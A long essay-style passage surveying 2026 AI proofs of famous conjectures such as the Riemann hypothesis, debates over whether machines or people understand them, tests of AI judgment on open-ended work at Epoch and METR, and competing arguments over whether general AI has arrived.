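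The Riemann proof does not have this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so nobody had tailored the statement to the proof. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The volunteers also had to consider bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of such bugs in 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding them. The volunteers therefore ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these, including one Breitner wrote, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result and expressed "full confidence" in it.

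None of this explains how the proof works. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at five minutes a page, eight hours a day and 250 days a year would take more than ten years.

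The length of the code is not evidence that people can't understand the proof, though. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that in September an Anthropic model translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, following a 1995 exposition that specialists had been reading for three decades. The translation took 13 million lines. A formal proof spells out everything a mathematician would skip, so 17 million lines may or may not contain just a few ideas that fit into a lecture course.

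### Knowing that and knowing why

To understand why something is true, a person has to connect it with other things, and two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ in how well they help with this. For example, adding up the odd numbers in order always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof uses algebra: if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Another proof starts with one pebble and builds larger squares by adding L-shaped borders along two sides. Each border makes the square one row and one column larger, and the borders contain 3, 5, 7 pebbles and so on.

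Both proofs show that the rule never fails, but for most people the second explains it better. It also suggests a new question: how much do you have to add to a cube to get the next one? The answers are 7, 19, 37, 61 and so on. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, played with these numbers when he was about 11, hoping to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls noticing a regularity in the gaps between them, which are 12, 18, 24 and so on. He never found the proof, but he understood the subject much better when he studied it later.

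The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out what holds in a similar case and why. This makes understanding easier to test, since an examiner can ask someone to do each of these things.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that understanding was the purpose of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts how, in a 1994 essay, he replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding. In the same essay, Thurston discussed the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought people were uneasy about the proof because they wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and that their unease had little to do with doubts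 about its correctness.

The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case. Most number theorists already believed it, and computers had confirmed it for the first ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function. The proof made them certain, but many had hoped a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true.

### The medalists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They did not dispute what the systems could do. They wrote that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

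1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
2. The proxy used to work. Whoever solved a famous problem almost always had a new idea, and other people then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook.
3. AI companies announce solutions in a rush, often without isolating the new ideas or citing the work they build on.
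4. So the number of solved problems can now rise without a matching rise in understanding, and mass-produced answers may even "destroy fertile ground".

The second step is about construct validity. Solving a famous problem was a good test of insight as long as only people took it.

Gowers agreed with much of this but did not sign. In his view, some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, others mainly want to understand and value problem-solving as a means, and neither temperament is wrong. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that the standard for understanding changes. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages by many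 authors, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expected groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they had with human ones.

These replies are about whether people will understand the new mathematics. Whether the machines understand it is a separate question, and so is whether their success tells us anything about general intelligence.

### Does the machine understand?

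If a person proved a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades, we would conclude that they understood the subject. Almost all the legal steps a solver could take in a proof lead nowhere, so one that keeps choosing useful steps must have some grasp of which ones matter. Exhaustive search can't explain the October results, since Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

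There is also evidence that AI can carry an idea over to a different case. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace one kind of space with a less regular object from another field. Someone who had only memorized Sauer's papers would not have known to use it there.

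The trick was still Sauer's, and other results also used human ideas. OpenAI's model gave two proofs of its Poincaré result. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Kim Morrison (2026) reports that one follows a research program Morrison developed with two colleagues. The Lean proof formalizes the other. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, moving from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the Riemann proof is weaker evidence about Claude alone than the headlines suggested. But mathematicians have always used each other's methods, and nobody takes that as a reason to deny that they understand their theorems.

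The systems do worse at explaining. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This reverses the pattern in the Potemkin experiments, where models could define a concept but not apply it. An unintelligible solution is only moderate evidence against understanding, since many good mathematicians write badly.

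The evidence for understanding in the process sense is incomplete. Lean checks that every step of the finished proof is valid, but not how the model found it. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Gowers's group had spent years studying how people find proofs so that computers could do the same, and he concedes that language models now succeed without any such insights. The models' methods may therefore be quite unlike ours, so their results don't show that they have a human kind of understanding.

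### Do people come to understand?

People can study a published proof, and some have started. Morrison set up a public plan for checking the unverified Poincaré proof in Lean and invited mathematicians to improve it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 October papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

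In the 1970s, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. He thought it still had interesting questions, but people had heard that he was clearing it out, and his papers were too dense to help newcomers. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and left more of the theorems for others to prove, and the field grew. A company that releases 372 results in a day might also drive mathematicians out of a subject without meaning to.

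It matters a lot whether mathematicians get credit for explaining what a machine has proved. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit traditionally given for proving an open problem. AI systems may also learn to write better explanations, though a reader would still have to work through them.

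### How far beyond mathematics?

These results fulfill the 1957 prediction of an important new theorem. They also cover a much wider range than Deep Blue's victory did, because topology, number theory and fluid flow require very different methods. A system that can do research in all of them is not narrow in the way a chess program is.

But the successes are not independent evidence for general intelligence, because the problems share a feature that most human work lacks. Each has an exact statement, and a computer can in principle check a proposed proof. Such checks help in training, as they do with other reasoning models, and in selecting results afterwards. OpenAI's model got results on about 9% of the problems it tried, which is extraordinary for open problems, and a company that can check proofs can publish the successes and leave out the rest. If the model can detect its own failures,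 that ability might carry over to other work. If it needs a checker to detect them, the same success rate would be much less useful in a law office or a ministry, where a computer can't verify an argument, and tests on open-ended tasks do show lower performance.

Mathematics also has a part that can't be checked, because no program can verify that a question is worth asking. The medalists count formulating new questions among the abilities that years of training develop. Mathematicians had already judged all the problems in djbinder's ranking worth asking, since they had posed them and spent years writing about them.

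## Judgment in open-ended work: what tests of AI agents show

Work is open-ended when no program can check whether it was done well. Choosing which mathematical question to ask is open-ended, and so is much ordinary office work. Someone who plans an experiment, designs a chart or runs a shop has to decide what matters and when the result is good enough, and people usually call this judgment. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested language models on such work, often as agents, which use software and take many steps on their own. The results bear on Brian Cantwell Smith's claim that computers reckon but do not judge.

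### Reckoning and judgment

Smith's 2019 essay in Scientific American, *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the argument of his book. He uses "reckoning" to mean manipulating representations that a system receives as input. The Logic Theorist and its successors reasoned in many steps from a few exact facts, while neural networks draw shallow inferences from a huge number of weakly related facts, such as the pixels of an x-ray. Smith counted both as reckoning, though he thought the networks were a real advance because they can retain a tumour's density, contrast and shape, where an older program would have recorded only that the patient had lung cancer.

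A system with judgment also has to check its representations against the world and defer to the world when the two differ. Smith wrote that if he seemed to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it had. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because cups don't jump. Judgment also covers what nobody has put into words. People entrust childcare to adults because a child might let a catastrophe happen and then protest, "But I did everything you said!" Finally, the system must have something at stake. It must care whether its thoughts are true, or "give a damn", as the philosopher John Haugeland put it.

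Smith then asked whether neural networks, with faster processors, more data and better algorithms, would ever equal or surpass people. He answered, "No, it will not." His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence equal to a person's requires judgment.
2. Judgment requires a commitment to the world, which means caring about the truth and having something to lose.
3. AI systems only manipulate representations, and nothing is at stake for them.
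4. So these methods will not produce general intelligence, however much computing power they get.

Researchers can test some of what Smith expected of judgment:

- *Suspecting a mistake*: when a result looks impossible, does the system look for an error of its own?
- *Going beyond the instructions*: does it deal with something important that nobody mentioned?
- *Changing the categories*: when the terms it was given don't fit the situation, does it find better ones?

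These tests can't show whether a system cares. That matters less if caring is necessary for these three abilities, as Smith believed, because a system that doesn't care will then fail the tests. But if a system with nothing to lose passes them reliably, his forecast about what machines can do is wrong. He could still refuse to call it judgment, but he would have lost his reason for expecting machines to fall short of people. Some evidence already counts against him on the third ability. GPT-6 Astra made up its own terms for the objects and controls in the ARC games, though those games are much simpler than most work.

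### Similar ratings on different grounds

If a model's verdicts match those of experts, it judges well in the performance sense. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, examined whether the match extends beyond the verdicts. They had six language models rate the reliability of news outlets and compared the results with ratings from two professional assessors, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. People without special training also rated outlets, following the same procedure as the models of choosing criteria, looking up content from the outlet, and justifying a rating.

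The models often matched the experts but relied on different criteria from the human participants. In a summary that Bownds (2025) reproduces in *The illusion of judgment in LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the models may go by "lexical associations and statistical priors", that is, by the wording that reliable outlets tend to use and by what is usually true of such outlets. The researchers coined "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

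This would matter in practice even if the ratings were accurate. A model that has learned to treat capital letters and the word "shocking" as signs of unreliability will be right about most sensational tabloids, but it will miss an invented story written in sober prose. The pneumonia networks had a similar weakness with patients who had asthma.

Members of the team made a stronger claim in Scientific American. They argued that a person reading a headline considers what to expect from the source and whether the event fits with how such things usually happen, and that language models "cannot carry out these steps". Their experiment doesn't show this, because a model's stated criteria, like its written steps, are weak evidence of what produced its answer. Models have also been trained on a lot of text about newspapers and how events usually unfold.

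A better way to find out what a rating depends on is to change something that shouldn't affect it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics, and varied what they told the models about the author. Given no information about the author, the models largely agreed with one another. All four agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a Chinese author. An outlet's record is a good reason to trust or distrust it, but an author's nationality has no bearing on whether a statement about public health is right, so these ratings rested partly on bad grounds. Many people's ratings do too, and a fair comparison would put people through the same experiment.

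### Work at Epoch AI

Ratings are a small part of most jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on whole tasks from its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first attempt, in which agents failed all three tasks taken from the job of one researcher, Anson Ho. By October 2026 the group had a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of experiments. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They tried each task once without human help, and Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it would set for an employee.

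Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the newer Fable met 82% and the newer Astra met 65%. None of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

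A model can score 82% on individual requirements and still fail most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 65%, it will do so about 1% of the time. The requirements that models miss also tend to be the difficult ones, as Bar-Hillel found with translation. In October, for example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

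Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the index didn't predict the 17-point difference in their work. The benchmarks in the index don't measure everything Epoch needs from its staff.

One failure in the October round closely resembles Smith's coffee cup example. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup.

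*DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, describes a failure similar to that of Smith's child. A client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Owners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that both dates satisfy this rule. But it didn't mention, as a good accountant would have without being asked, that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. She would need to know this if the sale was delayed or fell through.

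Hong's November report describes further problems that models had with research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference may be the most serious of these problems, because it blocks the usual remedy for unreliable work, trying several times and keeping the best result. Suppose a model's drafts are good enough 20% of the time. If it writes ten, there is an 89% chance that at least one is good enough. A proof checker can find that draft in mathematics, but in open-ended work the model has to find it, and a model that can't tell good drafts from bad ones will still submit a good enough draft only 20% of the time.

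Agents have also had some successes. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking the newer Fable for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, with hardly any other instructions. The model produced a video with a twist ending, in which he saw "judgment and playfulness and cleverness". This is one user's opinion of one product, but the request left nearly every decision to the model. Mollick still found gaps between Fable and human experts, which he thought had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

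### Four months in charge of a shop

Epoch's tasks each ended when the model handed in its work, but in a business, a bad decision one month can cause trouble the next. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) reports on a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave requests without considering the consequences, and the article blames its poor judgment.

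This is a secondhand report, and the loss alone is weak evidence of poor judgment, since many new shops lose money under human managers. The loss would be more informative if a person had run a similar shop with the same stock, rent and budget for comparison. The other two details are better evidence, because any manager knows that a shop needs premises and staff. They also illustrate what Smith meant by stakes, since an eviction would have hurt the owners and employees but not the AI. But people with a lot to lose also fall behind on the rent, so having a stake doesn't guarantee good judgment.

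The article also includes contrary evidence. OpenAI asked two models to build a website for someone looking for work in a new field. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into, because the request left this out and the rest of the work depended on it. OpenAI picked the example for its own launch, so it shows that Astra can do this but not how often it does.

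### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. A plausible reason for such a gap is that the training behind reasoning models rewards answers that a program can check, as in code and mathematics. Developers can't easily apply this training to the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

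Ten days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results on both kinds of task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. They found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

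The models were still much weaker on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results did not surprise him.

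The Remote Labor Index tracks AI performance over time on work that only people can grade. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and evaluators compare each AI result with one from a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects in which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Some of that increase came from better software around the models.

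| Measure | Who or what decides success | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Mostly a program | About 1 hour | Up to 27 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | 2.5% of projects | 15.8% of projects |
| Epoch's work tasks | Epoch's researchers | 65% of requirements | 82% of requirements |

So Kapoor and his co-authors and METR can both be right, because models can improve on both checkable and open-ended tasks while the gap between the two widens. It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening. The time horizon grew 27-fold and the freelance score about sixfold, but comparing these growth rates doesn't settle the question, because the freelance score is a percentage and can't rise above 100, while the time horizon is measured in hours and has no upper limit. To measure the gap, researchers would need to give each new generation of models checkable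 and open-ended tasks that take people equally long.

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. Someone who concludes that AI could then do a month of any office job is assuming that success at checkable tasks predicts success at other tasks. METR's own results on designing tests are a reason to doubt that assumption.

The definition of the time horizon also leaves out a difference between checkable and open-ended work. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The lower rate may be enough for checkable work, but in open-ended work someone has to review everything to find the failures.

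### Missing judgment, context or training

The failures so far have at least three possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. The models may lack information that an experienced employee would have. They may lack practice, because developers have trained them mainly on tasks that a program can grade. Or they may lack judgment itself, in which case more information and practice would be of limited help.

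The simplest test for missing context is to give the same folder of background material to skilled people from outside the organization. If they fail as often as the models do, the folder lacks context the task requires. Epoch's result on data centers suggests this kind of gap, because two models matched contractors, who also lack an employee's background. But missing context can't explain every failure. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read. And when Astra misread its experiment, the evidence it needed was in its own results. A researcher could ask a model in Astra's position what might have caused the blanks. If it immediately named the output limit, it would have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, like the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it.

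Rising scores fit the idea that the models lack training, but they don't show what the training produces. A developer could hire designers to grade thousands of charts and train a model on their verdicts, then do the same for tax returns and shop accounts. The model's scores would rise in each field, but only through training on each task, which is the kind of skill Chollet warned about in 2019. If training on charts and tax returns also made the model better at running a shop, that would be evidence of a more general ability. The best test is therefore a model's first attempt at a kind of work that its developers did not prepare it for.

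People mostly acquire judgment on the job, and a new employee's first report often comes back with many comments. Epoch's models got only one attempt and no comments, so their scores are closer to those of an employee in the first week. A fairer trial would return the graded work and then assign a different task. If the mistakes disappeared and did not return in other kinds of work, the models had only lacked experience. In July, Epoch had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports hardly any evidence that they improved with experience. Newer models did learn within a single ARC game, but learning from a manager's comments over several months is a much larger step.

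The best evidence that a model lacks judgment would be that it can't tell good work from bad even when it has the necessary information and practice. The models' preference for their own output looks like this, and so do METR's results on philosophical arguments. But the preference could also be a bias toward a familiar style, like the bias against Chinese authors, and developers might be able to train that away. To test this, researchers could have someone rewrite the model's draft and the human one in the same style, then ask the model to choose again. If it now picked the better draft, its bias toward a familiar style had been overriding a sound standard. The model would lack that standard if it still chose badly and also chose badly between two drafts by other people.

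The evidence so far suggests that gaps in training explain most of these failures at least as well as a permanent lack of judgment does. Smith's forecast implies that scores on open-ended work will level off below those of good professionals, however much the models practice. Epoch's best score rose by 17 points in under a month, if the October and November rounds are comparable, and the freelance score is rising too. Neither shows any sign of leveling off yet, though both are still in a range where a limit would be hard to detect.

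## The claims of 2026 that general AI has arrived

Some people think general AI is already here, even without better results on office work. Four academics argued this in *Nature* in February 2026. In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia said much the same, with hardly any argument. Other researchers had already tried to make the question answerable by writing definitions of general intelligence against which people can score AI systems.

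### The argument in *Nature*

The four academics are Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist, Leon Bergen, a linguist, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who helped run the 2025 Turing test.) Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

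1. People have general intelligence. Some deny even this, but the article sets their view aside.
2. General intelligence takes enough breadth, meaning ability in fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth in each. No exact threshold exists, but clear cases help. People have it and pocket calculators don't.
3. It doesn't take perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, or more ability than people have.
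4. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should treat machines the same way.
5. Language models now supply stronger evidence of this kind than we ask of individual people.
6. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence for the fifth step. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which the Turing test result covers. The middle, expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and his co-authors claimed only the lower two tiers for the models of early 2026. The proofs of famous mathematical conjectures that autumn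 are a reasonable start on the third.

The argument uses the performance sense throughout, so it avoids the usual shift between meanings. Its weak point is the fourth step. When someone passes a doctoral exam in physics, we also assume she can remember what she did yesterday and notice when a plan has gone wrong. The experiments on defining and applying concepts suggest we can't assume this of a language model, so the same exam result supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a person. The evidence in the article is strongest for mathematics, science and language.

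### One comparison for each objection

Much of the article answers objections. These are the main ones:

| Objection: language models… | Reply |
|---|---|
| have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. |
| know only words | Language stores knowledge about reality, and models use it to suggest experiments in biology and materials science. |
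| have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. We would also call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. |
| have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of correct answers, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. |
| make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently. |
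| need too much data to learn | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year. |

Chen and colleagues argue that "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" are dogma rather than a scientific theory, in reply to people who keep predicting that models will fail at the next, harder thing.

The reply is correct about skill at chess. But Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so he would say that the player who needed one year is more intelligent, and nothing in the reply shows that he is wrong.

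Another problem is that each reply uses a different comparison. Hawking could hardly move, but he had goals and learned from experience. The oracle has no goals, but it doesn't make things up. The replies are good evidence that a mind can do without any one of these things, but they don't show that it can do without all of them at once.

In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that the article also changes its standard. It first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it a human-centred bias to require one of those things, control of a body. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but it doesn't meet the article's original definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the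 same thing. It objects more to the question than to the answer, because human-level intelligence involves many intertwined abilities, and the answer to "does AI have it?" can be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Are people and models comparable?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, disputes the fourth step. The article treats people and language models as two black boxes that we judge by their outputs, but Vannacci thinks that only people are black boxes. We got the concept of intelligence from people, and have no explanation other than intelligence for what they do. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, and in his view this known mechanism is enough to explain the models' behavior without assuming that they understand anything. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, someone would have to show that its known mechanism can't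 fully account for what it does.

Every machine works by some mechanism, so a machine could meet that standard only if nobody knew how it worked. People would stop meeting it if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains very little. For example, it doesn't explain why a model proved one conjecture and failed at another. Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful."

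The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently, also in a comment on Daily Nous. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocery, but not in a place where many people have spent years making things that look like fruit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a good fake passes a quick look half the time and a real apple always passes. If one item in 1,000 is fake, an item that passes has a more than 99.9% chance of being an apple. If 900 in 1,000 are fake, 450 fakes pass along with the 100 real apples, so the chance is only about 18%. Maudlin argues that it is likewise not biased to take into account that one answer came from a person and the other from an engineered system. We infer that other people are intelligent because we think they do something similar to what we do, and we have much less reason to think this of a language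 model.

Maudlin is right about the process sense, but his wax apple comparison doesn't work for the performance sense. A wax apple looks like food but can't be eaten, whereas a proof that a computer has checked is a real proof, whoever or whatever found it. When a test requires actual results, it matters less that engineers wanted the system to seem intelligent than when the test depends on impressions, as the Turing test does.

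### Does success on tests show generality?

Gary Marcus and two Italian researchers, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions and that developers can train models on similar material, so high scores are weak evidence of how models will perform in new and uncertain situations. The paper cites a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

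They also give more detail about the study on rating news outlets, which Quattrociocchi co-authored. When the evidence about an outlet was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge. The models tended to give confident ratings anyway, even when the material said that the facts were uncertain. The final ratings alone would not have shown this difference, which matters a great deal in a hospital or a court.

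Two of their other arguments are weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and surveys in which few firms report worthwhile returns. But a company can take years to reorganize around a new machine, however capable it is. They also played down the mathematical results. At the time these were mostly solutions to scattered problems of Paul Erdős, some of them obscure, a description that doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis.

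They also claim that recent writers have weakened the term "artificial general intelligence", which originally required flexibility and learning. The early definitions given in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) partly support this. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, meant systems that rival the brain and can do the work of a human intelligence in almost any operation. The definition in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book Ben Goertzel co-edited, required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. The *Nature* article's definition requires less learning than the book's. But the two early definitions already differed, so the term had no single original meaning.

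The reply also makes two objections that don't fit together well. The first is that existing tests are too easy, which better tests would fix. The second is that similar behavior gives "no insight" into whether the right processes are at work, so no test of behavior would help. Marcus can't fully believe the second, because he has elsewhere named tasks at which he would accept success as strong evidence of generality.

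### Feser and the stage magician

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks the *Nature* article assumes what it sets out to prove. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three complaints about its definition:

- It is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a perfect imitation of intelligence would satisfy it too. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite.
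- It lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematics and science, instead of saying what intelligence is. Water is clear, but what makes it water is its chemical composition.

For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another.

Listing the tasks is an easy way to remove the circularity. The charge about imitation is more serious, and Feser is right that the definition can't distinguish intelligence from a perfect imitation of it. But Chen and his co-authors hold that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, so for them the two are the same. They beg the question only against someone who already believes there is a difference. Feser also begs the question when he writes that we know AI is a simulation because "mere mimicry" is all that computers are designed to do,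 since his opponents deny this.

Feser supports this with an analogy. However good a stage magician's tricks are, we know they aren't magic, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce magic. He thinks computers respond only to the physical shape of symbols, not their meaning, so better programs only make the illusion more convincing. This is close to Searle's argument. The analogy works only if we already know that physical processes of this kind can't produce intelligence. Nerve cells also respond to chemicals and voltages rather than meanings, yet people think. Feser can answer that there is more to the human intellect than nerve cells, a view he defends in a book, but his case against AI then depends on a theory of the soul that most of his opponents reject.

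Feser also treats evidence unevenly. He says a program shows its lack of understanding when it misreads a word with two meanings, but if a later version gets the word right, he says the illusion has improved. Feser never predicted that the program would keep failing, so this isn't the retreat that Chen and his co-authors complained about. But it means his view can't help anyone forecast what machines will do.

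### A score out of 100

A precise definition might help if the dispute is partly about a vague one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Marcus was one of the 33 people who signed the paper. It scores an AI on ten abilities, each counting for 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together.

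| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

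The zeros for storing memories come from tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, or the ending of a novel draft it read the day before. If GPT-5 became perfect at the other nine abilities and still couldn't do this, its total would be 90%, which looks like near success. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, compare the system to someone with amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores instead of the total alone.

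Equal weighting also gives the same score to very different systems. A blind adult would lose nearly all the points for visual processing, so they could hardly score above 90% either. Blind people clearly have general intelligence, while a worker who forgot everything overnight would struggle in almost any job.

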